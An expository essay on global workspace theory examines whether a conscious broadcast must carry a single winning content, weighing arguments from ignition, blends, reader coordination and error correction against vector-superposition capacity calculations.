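# Whether a global broadcast needs a single winning content

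## What a global broadcast is, and what "one content" can mean

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is a theory of how information becomes conscious. On his account, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel and largely in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared medium, the global workspace, from which many of those processes can read it. "Conscious" here means what philosophers call access conscious, which is to say that a person can report the information, reason with it and act on it. Many defenders add that only one content can occupy the workspace at a time. Others accept the workspace but doubt that limit or place it elsewhere in the system.

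Eric Schwitzgebel's *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* gives the example of someone trying to recall ancient Chinese philosophers. A memory process finds "Zhuangzi" without also retrieving German philosophers, British prime ministers or dog breeds. That search runs more or less on its own, but once it produces the name, the person can say it, type it, use it as a premise, picture the man, or try to memorize the name for an exam. Broadcast is this availability to many processes at once. Any process that takes the broadcast as input, such as speech, memory or motor planning, is a reader, and whatever the broadcast represents is the broadcast's content.

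The specialised processes produce far more information than the workspace can take in, so candidates compete for entry. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) divides the workspace's operation into uptake, broadcast and processing. Uptake is the competition for entry, and in Baars's version its outcome depends on how active a signal is, which rises when several processes boost it, and on whether the processes that receive the signal return positive feedback. A strong signal therefore fades if it gives them no new information. Broadcast sends the winning content to the receiving processes, which work on it in parallel. Processing operates on the content within the workspace one step at a time, as in Baars's example of combining "potato" and "soup" into the idea of potato soup.

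In *Global Workspace Dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) compare a global broadcast to a fire alarm, which goes to all responders because nobody can know beforehand which ones a given fire will need. Each responder then interprets the alarm using local knowledge. Baars and Franklin (2003) list among the theory's minimal assumptions that the workspace can integrate many competing and cooperating inputs, so a winning content need not come from one process. In *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) says that in Baars's model "only a single coalition of processors" sends its outputs to the workspace at any moment, but that coalition's joint output may already contain a good deal.

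### Ignition

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned Baars's psychological model into a hypothesis about neurons, the global neuronal workspace. The workspace consists of neurons with long axons that can receive signals from the specialised processes and send signals back to them. These neurons are spread through the brain but are densest in prefrontal, parietal and other associative areas. A content enters this network by ignition. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) defines ignition as the "sudden, coherent, and exclusive activation" of the workspace neurons that code for the current conscious content, while the remaining workspace neurons are inhibited.

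Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated how this could come about by feeding stimuli of different lengths into a model network with a hierarchy of areas. Every stimulus produced a pulse of activity in the two areas nearest the input. When a stimulus lasted longer than a threshold, the activity also reached the higher areas, which fed it back to the areas below. This feedback amplified the higher areas' own input until the whole loop sustained itself. Only neurons coding for one coherent object took part in the loop, and they inhibited neurons coding for competing objects.

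Recordings from people show a similar two-stage pattern. In a 2007 masking experiment, Dehaene and two colleagues flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and then, after a gap of 16 to 100 milliseconds, showed letters that could hide it. *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience* (Dehaene, 2026) describes the results. Early activity over visual cortex grew steadily with the evidence, while a later wave, around 370 milliseconds after the digit, rose sharply near the point where people began to report seeing the digit. *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann et al., 2025) describes the same pattern across many studies of faint stimuli. Early activity is roughly proportional to the stimulus, and it is followed by an all-or-none response in frontal and parietal cortex that lasts a few hundred milliseconds.

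Dehaene calls the all-or-none separation between conscious and non-conscious trials "true only in first approximation". An unseen stimulus may pass through almost all the same stages as a seen one, but more weakly and briefly, and he now describes ignition as the fast divergence of two trajectories.

### Vectors, superposition and crosstalk

Whether a workspace could hold several contents depends partly on how it encodes them. A network, natural or artificial, encodes a content as a pattern of activity over many units. This pattern can be written as a vector, a list with one number per unit, and pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit. A network can represent several contents in the same units by adding their vectors. The sum is called a superposition. One can check whether it includes a given content by measuring how far it points in that content's direction.

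*Spectral Superposition* (2026) contains a convenient example: a network that represents rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails in only three dimensions. Suppose that the three hand signs lie in one plane, at 120 degrees to each other, and that heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line at right angles to that plane. If every arrow has length 1, a reader that measures each direction gets these values:

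| Contents added together | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock and heads | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Rock and paper | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads and tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rock and heads do not disturb each other, because their directions are at right angles. When rock and paper are both present at full strength, each reads as half present. Heads and tails cancel out, so the reader gets nothing. This interference between contents in the same medium is called crosstalk. Crosstalk can also raise a reading instead of lowering it. When two directions are less than a right angle apart, "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating" (Elhage et al., *Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022).

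Machine-learning researchers often use "superposition" more narrowly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reserves the word for networks that represent more features (properties the network encodes) than they have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. In the broader sense of a sum of vectors, superposition need not cause crosstalk, as rock and heads show. Randomly chosen directions do cause it. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) reports no crosstalk with one stored item, some with two, and more with each further item. A reader can still often recover the parts. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) treats such a sum as a set of symbols, any of which a reader retrieves along with some noise from the rest.

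Crosstalk does more harm in some combinations of features than in others. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes interference when only one of two features is present from interference when both are. In the first case, a reader can often cope by ignoring weak values, such as the −0.5 for paper when only rock is present. In the second, it has to tell two features from one feature at an unusual strength. Features that never occur together avoid this second problem, so they can share dimensions with little harm.

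This matters for blends, which are broadcasts in which several candidate contents are present together, each at partial strength. If a network has given rival contents directions that are close together because they never co-occur, a blend of those rivals is the one combination its code handles badly. This problem comes from the layout. With many more dimensions, a network could give heads and tails directions almost at right angles, and a blend would then preserve both.

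### Four claims about a broadcast

The definition of ignition packs several claims into a few words, and accounts of the workspace often run them together. They are:

- single: the broadcast holds one content;
- exclusive: a content that gets in shuts its rivals out;
- discrete: a content is either in the broadcast or out of it;
- stable: a content persists long enough for readers to use it.

A broadcast can carry "one content" in one sense but not in another. For example, if a workspace carries only one content at a time, but at any strength from faint to full, its broadcast is single but not discrete. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) take a similar but distinct position, that contents may vary in intensity but their presence should be all-or-nothing.

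A content can also be partly in the broadcast because it reaches only some of the processes that read the broadcast. Schwitzgebel contrasts Dehaene's view that entry is all-or-nothing with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "fame in the brain", which comes in degrees. Some visual illusions change what people say about an object's size but not how wide they open their fingers to grasp it. If such cases are common, how far a content is in the broadcast depends on how many processes it influences. A defender of ignition can reply that these cases are atypical, or that specialised processes exchange some information outside the workspace.

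If rock and heads are again both fully present, the broadcast is discrete, because each content is clearly in it, but it is not single. This is true even if rock blocks paper and heads blocks tails. Each content then excludes its own rivals, but the broadcast still holds two contents. A broadcast can also be single without excluding anything, if there was only one candidate.

Stability is how long a content lasts, which is separate from whether it wins. A content could win outright and vanish after five milliseconds, before any reader had used it, while a blend could last unchanged for a minute. Baars and colleagues put the length of a broadcast at about 100 to 200 milliseconds, and Dehaene gives the same range as a minimum for the sustained activity of ignition. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard and colleagues (2009) also make a minimum duration and a minimum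 intensity conditions for a stimulus to reach the second stage of processing.

The masking experiment used one faint target at a time. Its results support a roughly discrete entry and a sustained response afterwards, but they provide little evidence about whether the broadcast is single or exclusive. A system that could ignite two contents side by side, each with its own sharp threshold, would produce the same curves when shown only one. To test whether the broadcast is single or exclusive, researchers have to present the system with at least two candidates.

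### Three readings of "one"

The claim that a global broadcast has a single content is ambiguous until we define "one content". On the narrowest reading, one content is one item, such as a digit, a word or a face. Few workspace theorists hold that view consistently. Baars and colleagues allow one to four unrelated items in a conscious moment, so they do not defend a single content in this sense. Dehaene comes closer when he predicts that people can consciously process only "a single mental object" at a time, but even one object has several features, such as colour, shape and place.

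On a wider reading, "one content" means one coherent scene, however many parts it has. Mashour and colleagues describe how attention to one feature of an object brings in its other features, even when different brain areas encode them, so that conscious perception contains "coherent, multifeature, and multimodal objects". Someone who watches a billiard ball roll across a table sees its colour, motion and position together. The parts have to fit together, and the broadcast has to record which belongs with which. This is called binding, and it distinguishes a red square beside a green circle from a green square beside a red circle.

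The remaining reading concerns interpretations that cannot both be right. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box, can look like a box seen from above or from below. In binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different picture, and experience alternates between the two. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take rivalry as a sign that a person cannot consciously experience inconsistent visual information at the same time. On this reading, the cube seen from above counts as one candidate, even though it has many edges and faces.

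The wider reading becomes untestable if any collection of parts may count as one content, because every possible broadcast would then be single. Rock and heads, for example, would together count as "a moment in a game". Dehaene defines a conscious content by the pattern of active workspace neurons, "a neural vector". A sum of vectors is itself a vector, so by that definition alone a superposition of fifty contents is also one content.

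A recent dispute shows how hard it is to count contents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that about 25 concepts are active together in the J-space, a set of directions inside a language model that dispose it to say particular words. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that many of these concepts may be facets of a single object or scene, and that the whole may be best understood as a single "state of mind". They may well be right, since some of the concepts are redundant. But unless we specify in advance what would make two concepts belong to different states of mind, any number of active concepts fits their thesis.

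The version of the thesis worth testing is that incompatible candidates must be settled before broadcast, where settling is the move from a mixture of candidates to one of them. Two candidates are incompatible if they cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time, or if nobody could carry out both. This version allows the broadcast of a crowded scene but rules out a half-and-half mixture of two cubes. It is false if both candidates reach many readers and only the speech system settles on one, in order to produce a word.

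Doubt differs from a blend. "A box seen from above, or possibly from below" is one coherent content about two possibilities, and a person can report it. In a blend, both boxes are present at partial strength, and nothing in the broadcast marks them as alternatives. If an experiment finds traces of both candidates, researchers have to establish whether the traces reflect doubt or a blend before the result counts against the thesis.

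Defenders of a single winner hold that incompatible contents must compete until one wins, because a blend would interfere with itself and give the processes that read it nothing coherent to act on. Defenders of superposition hold that one broadcast can carry many contents at once, even incompatible ones, as long as each reader can pick out what it needs. A third view is that a broadcast may carry many contents, and the limit arises only when some process has to use them. For example, a mouth can say only one word at a time.

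## The case for one winner

Baars (1988) based the one-at-a-time limit on a requirement that broadcasts be consistent. In *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, he compares the mind to a hall of experts who understand little of each other's jargon and share one large blackboard. Any expert may try to write a message on it, and the others may support or oppose it. A message that meets strong immediate opposition cannot stay on the board, so any message that stays has at least the experts' tacit consent.

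He derives two further limits from this. Contradictory messages can't be merged, so the experts have to post them one after another, which makes broadcasts serial. Broadcasts also have limited capacity, because while one message is on the board, irrelevant and contradictory messages have to stay off it.

The argument shows that contradictory messages must appear one at a time, but it doesn't show that capacity is limited, because an irrelevant message doesn't contradict anything. "It is raining" and "the kettle is on" can share a board without inconsistency. One of them would have to stay off only if the board were short of space, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

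Baars also gives a functional argument that broadcasts must go out one at a time, because each must reach the whole system and there is only one system. But one message can have many parts, just as every subscriber to a newspaper receives the same issue with dozens of unrelated stories. Baars's conclusion follows only if the medium or its receivers cannot handle more than one item at once. He later considers whether more than one consistent message could enter the workspace within a single cycle of about 100 milliseconds, finds this difficult to decide, and assumes one message "for the sake of simplicity". On that assumption, people who feel conscious of several things at once are looking back over contents that switched quickly. So although Baars argues that a broadcast must be consistent, he ends up assuming that it is single. In 2013, Baars and colleagues still wrote that the limited capacity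 of consciousness had no satisfactory functional explanation, though they suggested that it may be a necessary drawback of global access.

Baars's theory also leaves open how strictly a winner excludes its rivals. A message needs support from many processes to get onto the board, but those processes cannot support a message they have not received. Baars calls this the Threshold Paradox and offers two solutions. Messages might pass through a series of smaller workspaces, each with a wider audience than the last. Or every candidate might get global access for a moment too short to report, and the one that attracts support would then stay. Under the second solution, the losers also reach all the readers, and the winner only limits how long they remain on the board.

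### Who else argues for a single content

Several other accounts assume a single winner without giving a reason. Newman and Baars (1993) describe computer programs in which the coalition that comes to dominate a common working memory creates one unified "global message". Because this message combines the work of the whole coalition, it is single in the way a scene is. This does not show whether a broadcast with two such messages would fail.

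Crick and Koch write that the information reaching the eyes is not enough to give the brain "its unique interpretation of the visual world", so the brain must add past experience, either its own or what its ancestors passed on in their genes. They assume the interpretation is unique and explain how the brain achieves it. Mashour and colleagues include the word "exclusive" in their definition of ignition, but the definition only describes exclusion and doesn't justify it.

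The Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model of the workspace by the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, has a workspace that holds one chunk of information at a time. A model with this design can show how much a system could do with one content, but not that a system with two would do worse.

The case for one winner therefore depends on showing what goes wrong when a broadcast contains incompatible candidates. Three arguments are worth considering: one about the quality of the blend, one about the coordination of its readers, and one about the build-up of errors over many steps.

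### Blends can be worse than either part

1. Two incompatible candidates can both be good even though a mixture of them is bad.
2. If a broadcast contains a blend of such candidates, its readers will act on the mixture.
3. A system that acts on a bad mixture does worse than a system that acts on either candidate.
4. So a workspace should settle incompatible candidates before it broadcasts.

A person walking towards a tree can avoid it by turning 30 degrees to the left or 30 degrees to the right. If one process produces the left turn and another produces the right, the average of the two leads straight into the tree.

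An uneven blend can fail too. Suppose the tree blocks every heading within 20 degrees of straight ahead. If the right-hand detour has weight *w* and the left-hand detour has weight 1 − *w*, the walker heads 30(2*w* − 1) degrees to the right. With 80% of the weight on the right, that is 18 degrees, and the walker still hits the tree. To pass it on the right, the walker needs *w* to exceed five sixths, or about 83%.

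The Necker cube is a similar case in perception. Its front and back faces swap places between its two readings. If the visual system averaged the depths from both readings, the two faces would be at the same depth and the box would look flat. This would match the ink on the page but would not help someone pick up a box. Baars points out that people never see such a mixture, and that all the corners of the front face appear at the same depth.

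Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the same demand for consistency in the impossible trident, a drawing that seems to have three prongs at one end and two at the other. People who trace it with their eyes see alternating images, because no single object fits the whole drawing. Baars and colleagues explain the demand by saying that mutually exclusive broadcasts "tend to degrade each other", citing binocular rivalry as an example. Rivalry shows that one image displaces the other, but since people mostly do not see a lasting blend of the two, it is weak evidence about how well they could use a blend.

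The first premise is true of some candidates and false of others. If every value between two good values is also good, averaging does no harm and often helps. For example, the average of two rough estimates of the distance to the tree is usually better than either one. Baars himself describes how the brain combines the two eyes' slightly different views into one scene with depth. The views compete only when they differ too much to fit together. A workspace therefore needs to combine some inputs and choose between others, and the argument applies only when the workspace has to choose.

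Whether the second premise holds depends on how the workspace encodes headings and how the reader decodes them. If the workspace stores a heading as a single number, 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right sum to zero, and nobody can recover the two proposals. If it has many units that each stand for a different heading, a blend produces two peaks of activity, one at each detour. A reader that takes the higher peak then steers around the tree, but one that computes the centre of all the activity still steers into it.

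By this argument, something has to choose between the proposals before the legs move, but it has to choose before broadcast only if the code or the readers would otherwise average the proposals.

### Readers must agree

Another reason to select a single content before broadcast is that all the processes receiving it belong to one body. Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, observes that an animal's body cannot move in two directions at once. He argues that the specialised processes compete for the workspace but share the purpose of keeping this body well, which they can do only by moving its muscles. This gives them a common standard by which one candidate can count as the most relevant to the situation.

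Shanahan's argument explains why it makes sense to talk about a winner at all. It does not show that a blend would fail. To reach that conclusion, a defender has to add something about how readers behave when they receive a blend:

1. Several readers control parts of one body.
2. The body acts well only if these readers follow the same candidate.
3. If the broadcast is a blend, each reader has to choose a candidate for itself.
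4. Readers that choose separately will often choose differently.
5. So the workspace should choose once, on behalf of all of them.

Suppose five readers control the walker's eyes, head, arms, trunk and legs. The broadcast is an even blend of left and right, and each reader picks a side at random, independently of the others. The probability that all five pick left is 1/32, and the same is true for right, so they agree one time in 16. In general, *n* readers agree with probability 2<sup>1−*n*</sup>, which is 1 in 512 for ten readers. An uneven blend does not help much if readers still choose at random in proportion to the weights. With 80% of the weight on one side, five readers agree about a third of the time.

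A critic can reply that the readers do not have to choose at random, because they could share a rule such as "take the stronger candidate, and if the two are equal, go left". If every reader receives exactly the same blend and applies this rule, they always agree, and the workspace does not have to choose between the candidates. Evolution or learning could plausibly give them such a rule, so the figure of one in 16 applies to readers that have no way to coordinate.

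The rule can fail when the readers do not receive exactly the same input. Suppose right leads left by 0.55 to 0.45, and each reader measures this lead of 0.1 with an independent error whose standard deviation is also 0.1. Each reader then picks the stronger candidate about 84% of the time, and all five agree only about 42% of the time. With the same errors but a lead of 0.7 to 0.3, all five agree more than 99.9% of the time. A shared rule therefore works well only when one candidate is clearly ahead.

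Disagreement can also arise if the blend changes over time and some readers sample it later than others, or if some readers have private information. For example, the process that controls balance may have information that the ground slopes away on the left, while the process that controls the eyes does not.

A fixed rule such as "always go left" would work despite errors in measuring strength, but it ignores the evidence. If readers used it only for close calls, they would disagree about which calls are close.

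The workspace could broadcast both candidates with a clear marker showing which one to follow, which is a simpler remedy than removing the loser. For two candidates, the marker needs only one bit. Readers that control movement would follow the marker, while memory could store both options. A defender may answer that a workspace with such a marker has already chosen between them, since it presents one plan and one labelled alternative. This is a fair answer, and it preserves the claim that the workspace must choose between incompatible candidates before broadcast. But it gives up the stronger claim that the winner must exclude the loser from the broadcast.

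Shanahan holds that a system cannot broadcast A and broadcast B without also broadcasting their combination. A workspace that broadcast "go left" and "go right" as two instructions would therefore also broadcast an instruction to do both, which no body could carry out. This counts against unmarked blends of incompatible instructions, but not against "go left, although right was nearly as good", which is coherent. If A and B are compatible, the principle makes their combination one content, so it doesn't limit how much a single broadcast can hold.

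### Chains need clean-up

Even if all the readers agree at one moment, small errors can accumulate over many steps of thought. Digital circuits deal with this problem by restoring each signal to a clean 0 or 1 before passing it on. The workspace seems to need something similar, because Newman and Baars describe it as a loop in which each global message goes back to the specialised processes, which then compete to produce the next one.

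1. In a chain of reasoning, each broadcast is an input to the next step.
2. Each step adds some noise.
3. Without correction, the noise builds up until one content looks like another.
4. A system that replaces each noisy content with the nearest clean one removes small errors before they can build up.
5. So a workspace that supports long chains should broadcast clean contents and not values in between.

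Suppose the code for A is 0 and the code for B is 1. A chain starts at A, and every step adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 25 steps it is 0.5, which is the distance from A to the halfway point. About 16% of runs therefore end up closer to B.

If the system rounds the value to the nearest code after every step, the chain goes wrong only when a single step produces an error of more than 0.5, or five standard deviations. That happens about once in 3.5 million steps, so over 25 steps about 7 runs in a million end at the wrong code.

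| Steps | Runs nearer the wrong code, without correction | Runs at the wrong code, with snapping |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6% | 1 in a million |
| 25 | 16% | 7 in a million |
| 100 | 31% | 29 in a million |

Snapping is this effective only because the noise per step is small compared with the distance between the codes. If the standard deviation per step were 0.5, snapping would leave the system at the wrong code after 25 steps in about 50% of runs, which is no better than guessing. Without snapping, about 42% of runs would end up nearer the wrong code. Each snap discards information about the starting point that the unrounded value still contained, and with this much noise that loss outweighs the benefit. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a real network gains from discretised steps.

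The argument supports discrete contents but gives no reason to have only one. In the network from the previous section, the hand signs and the coin faces had directions at right angles to each other. At every step, the network could separately clean up the hand sign to rock and the coin to heads. The broadcast would then contain two contents, and the clean-up would protect both.

Clean-up also needs a stock of valid contents to use as replacements. This is awkward for a workspace, because Baars says its main use is solving problems that no single expert can solve, especially new ones. A system that replaced each whole broadcast with the nearest familiar one would erase new ideas along with the errors. It could avoid this by cleaning up familiar parts one at a time and letting them combine freely, but then it would have to represent several parts at once.

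### The cost of settling early

A second drawback of clean-up is that it removes doubt as well as noise. Suppose the value between 0 and 1 represents the probability of B, and it is currently 0.45, so A leads B by 55% to 45%. If the value drifted there from a clean 0, the system should reset it to 0. But if the evidence really was divided, resetting it discards the information that B has a 45% chance of being true. The system cannot distinguish these cases from the value alone, because it is 0.45 in both.

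Suppose A has a probability of 55% and B 45%, and a new clue arrives that is three times as likely if B is true as if A is true. The odds of A to B become 55:135, so B's probability should rise to about 71%. But a system that discarded B has given it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Unless something else restores B, the system will stay with A however much evidence for B arrives.

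We can also calculate how much waiting would help. Suppose the system knows that a clue will come and that such clues point to the right answer three times out of four. If it waits and follows the clue, it will be right 75% of the time, compared with 55% if it settles now. But someone about to walk into a tree may not have time to wait.

The best-known illustration in Baars's book depends on keeping alternatives available. Baars imagines several language experts trying to interpret the run-together sounds of "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". At the last two words, the vocabulary expert guesses "I" because that fitted the same sounds earlier. The grammar expert rejects this because "I" cannot be the object of "for", so the vocabulary expert proposes "ice" instead. If it had discarded "ice" as soon as it preferred "I", the experts could not have understood the sentence.

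Defenders of a single winner can reply that a losing candidate can stay in the brain without being broadcast. Baars cites evidence that the brain represents the unconscious meaning of an ambiguous word at the same time as the conscious one. New evidence can also overturn an interpretation that the visual system has settled on. Baars describes a room built by Adelbert Ames that looks rectangular, although its walls are trapezoids. A person who walks across it seems to grow or shrink, because the observer's visual system keeps assuming that the room is rectangular. After the observer throws a ping-pong ball against the opposite wall, the room looks distorted and the person appears to stay the same height.

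This reply works as long as some process outside the workspace keeps the losing candidate or can reconstruct it, receives the new evidence, and can reopen the competition. A system that only stops broadcasting the loser can therefore recover, but the objection holds against one that deletes the loser everywhere.

But recovery does not help readers that have to act in the meantime. If the broadcast contains only "A", they cannot distinguish a 55% lead from a 99% lead. A careful walker would slow down in the first case and not in the second. The workspace could broadcast the uncertainty, as in "probably A, possibly B", or it could broadcast the candidates in turn. Baars describes indecision as a slow competition in which people consider one side and then the other for seconds, minutes or hours. Both candidates then remain under consideration, although they are never broadcast together.

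### What the arguments support

The arguments support different parts of the claim that a broadcast has one winner:

| Argument | Single | Exclusive | Discrete | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blends can be worse than either part | No | Yes, for incompatible candidates, if the code or the readers average | No; in the example, a 90/10 blend still gets past the tree | No |
| Readers must agree | No | Only in part, since marking the winner is enough | In part, because close calls cause disagreement | Yes, until the slowest reader has read it |
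| Chains need clean-up | No | Only between alternatives for the same part | Yes, if the noise is small and the values in between carry no evidence | Yes, against drift over many steps |

None of these arguments shows that a broadcast must have a single content. They concern rival contents, and a workspace can settle every conflict between rivals and still broadcast many compatible contents together. A defender of one content at a time must also claim that the workspace has limited capacity. Baars assumed this for simplicity. The alternative is to infer it from human behaviour, such as the trouble people have doing two tasks at once.

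## The case for broadcasting many contents at once

A workspace can broadcast several contents at once by adding them together as vectors. Crosstalk between the contents limits how many it can combine, but in a broadcast with a few thousand units, the limit can be dozens. This is the main support for the view that a shared medium does not need a single winner.

### How many contents fit

Suppose a broadcast has *d* units and each possible content has its own random vector of length 1. The workspace adds the vectors of the *k* contents that are present. To test whether a particular content is present, a reader takes the dot product of the sum and that content's vector, multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

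A candidate that is present contributes exactly 1 to its own score. Each other content in the sum adds random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*d*. The variances add, so the noise from *k* contents has a standard deviation of √(*k*/*d*). A present candidate therefore scores about 1 and an absent one about 0, each with an error of roughly √(*k*/*d*). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of these scores for vectors with normally distributed entries.

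Suppose *d* is 4,096, there are 100,000 candidates, and the reader accepts any candidate that scores above 0.5:

| Contents present | Standard deviation of an absent candidate's score | Absent candidates accepted | Present contents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | About 70 | One in every 15 broadcasts |
| 400 | 0.31 | About 5,500 | About 22 |

With 25 contents, the reader accepts an absent candidate only if it deviates by at least 6.4 standard deviations, which happens in about one broadcast in 130,000. With about 56 contents, the reader accepts one absent candidate per broadcast on average. With 400 contents, the reader's list has more than 14 wrong entries for every right one.

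More units reduce the noise. Quadrupling *d* has the same effect on an absent candidate's score as cutting *k* to a quarter, so 100 contents in 16,384 units are about as easy to read as 25 contents in 4,096. The number of candidates, *m*, matters much less. A broadcast with 8*k* ln *m* units keeps the expected number of false positives below one, and squaring *m*, from 100,000 to 10 billion, only doubles that number of units. The workspace can therefore have a huge vocabulary, but the number of contents present at once is tightly limited.

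A reader can also raise its threshold. With 100 contents, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts false positives from about 70 to about 6, but the reader then misses one content in every two broadcasts.

The table assumes that all contents are equally strong. Suppose instead that 25 contents are present at full strength and another at a strength of 0.2. A reader that lowers its threshold to 0.1 to detect the weak one also accepts about 10,000 absent candidates. If the only other content is one strong one, the same threshold gives almost no false positives. So a reader can detect the weaker of two contents fairly easily, unless the broadcast also carries many others.

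### Related contents

A more serious assumption is that the directions are random and unrelated to which contents occur together. Random overlaps partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of *k*, whereas the total grows with *k* if the overlaps have the same sign. If an absent candidate has a dot product of just 0.02 with each of 25 present contents, the overlaps add up to 0.5, and the reader accepts the candidate about half the time. An overlap of 0.02 is hardly larger than the 0.016 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

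Some combinations of contents make an absent candidate look present, even when the directions are random. For any one of the 100,000 candidates, the 25 others whose directions lie closest to it have an average dot product with it of about 0.058. If exactly those 25 are present, the absent candidate scores about 1.5, more than a present one usually scores. Such combinations are extremely rare among random ones, but real contents don't combine at random. A kettle, a stove and a sink, for example, tend to appear together.

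Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap between related contents can also help. They trained a network to compress and then reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Words that often appeared together got overlapping directions, so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". This crosstalk strengthens the signal when both words are present. The network also used thresholds to limit false positives. When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" cancelled out.

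This arrangement relies on familiar combinations. Prieto and colleagues note that the crosstalk aligns less well with the signal when the correlations in new data differ from those in training. That is a drawback for a workspace, whose main use, according to Baars, is solving new problems.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure of crosstalk that depends on how often two features occur together as well as on how much their directions overlap. Two features that never occur together have zero interference by this measure, even if they share a direction. This is a sensible way to estimate how much interference a code usually produces. But a low score does not show that readers could handle a blend of rival contents, because the measure assigns such blends a probability of zero.

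### How sparsity and thresholds suppress crosstalk

Contents are sparse when only a few of the possible ones are present at a time. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* showed the effect of sparsity in a small network trained to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon.

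Heads and tails in the earlier example are such a pair of opposites. A reader that sets negative values to zero, as the ReLU function does, reads both features correctly unless both are present.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calculates how often two features are present at once. If each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, both are present with probability *p*², or one case in 400 when *p* = 5%. A reader that can only rescale its reading and add a constant does far worse than one with a threshold, leaving half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are. Sparsity therefore helps mainly because readers have thresholds.

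Readers could do better still by decoding all the contents jointly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares two kinds of reader that must recover every possible combination of *k* contents, not just typical ones. One takes a dot product for each candidate, as in the table above, while the other searches for the set of contents with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed sum. The number of units has to grow almost as fast as *k*² with dot products, but only roughly in proportion to *k* with the search. Going from 25 contents to 100 therefore takes about 16 times as many units in the first case and about four times as many in the second. Adding a threshold to each dot product does not change the first result much.

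The capacity of a broadcast depends partly on its readers. If a workspace serves speech, memory and motor planning, each of them would need the search, or they would sometimes misread certain combinations of contents.

Some defenders of a single winner accept that superposition works for storing contents. Dehaene and Naccache write that sparse concepts in a language model can share dimensions "without interference". The calculation supports the slightly weaker claim that the interference is usually small enough to ignore. The roughly 25 concepts that Gurnee and colleagues counted in the J-space would fit easily into 4,096 dimensions if their directions were random.

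### Computing with many contents

Readers have to combine contents as well as detect them, for example to notice that the kettle is on and nobody is in the kitchen. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it computes more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave a small example, a network that computed the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons.

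*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a more general method, which Hänni and colleagues published in 2024. It computes the AND of every pair of features, where the AND of two features is true when both are present:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, and set its threshold so that it fires when at least two of them are present.
2. To find out whether features A and B are both present, average the activity of all the neurons connected to both.
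3. If both are present, all of these neurons fire. If not, other features set off only a few of them, as long as few features are present.

The pairs share neurons, so the layer needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs. But the mathematical guarantee is much weaker at practical sizes. The required number of neurons grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, that power is already about 25 billion, before any constant factors.

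Li and colleagues give sharper figures for a simpler set-up, in which every AND has its own output unit and all the units read one superposed vector. When *k* contents are present out of *k*⁴ candidates, and in the limit of large *k*, detecting single contents takes about 18*k* ln *k* dimensions and computing all the pairwise ANDs takes about 50*k* ln *k*. In one simulation, 1,024 contents were present out of about 1.1 trillion candidates, in roughly 370,000 dimensions. Every pairwise AND was correct in 3,984 of 4,096 runs.

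Li and colleagues also find that errors come in bursts, because many outputs depend on the same few unlucky scores. This affects the argument that readers must agree, which is strongest when readers make independent errors. Crosstalk is already in the vector they all receive. Two readers that test for "left" with the same direction and threshold make the same mistake, so crosstalk alone does not make them disagree.

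Computing features does take more units than storing them. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that if a network of fixed depth and precision, with *d* units per layer, can be set up to compute any function in certain families, it can compute at most about *d*² features, ignoring a logarithmic factor. A layer that only stores features can hold exponentially many. Computation is more limited because the weights have to specify what the layer computes, and a layer of 4,096 units feeding another 4,096 has about 17 million weights.

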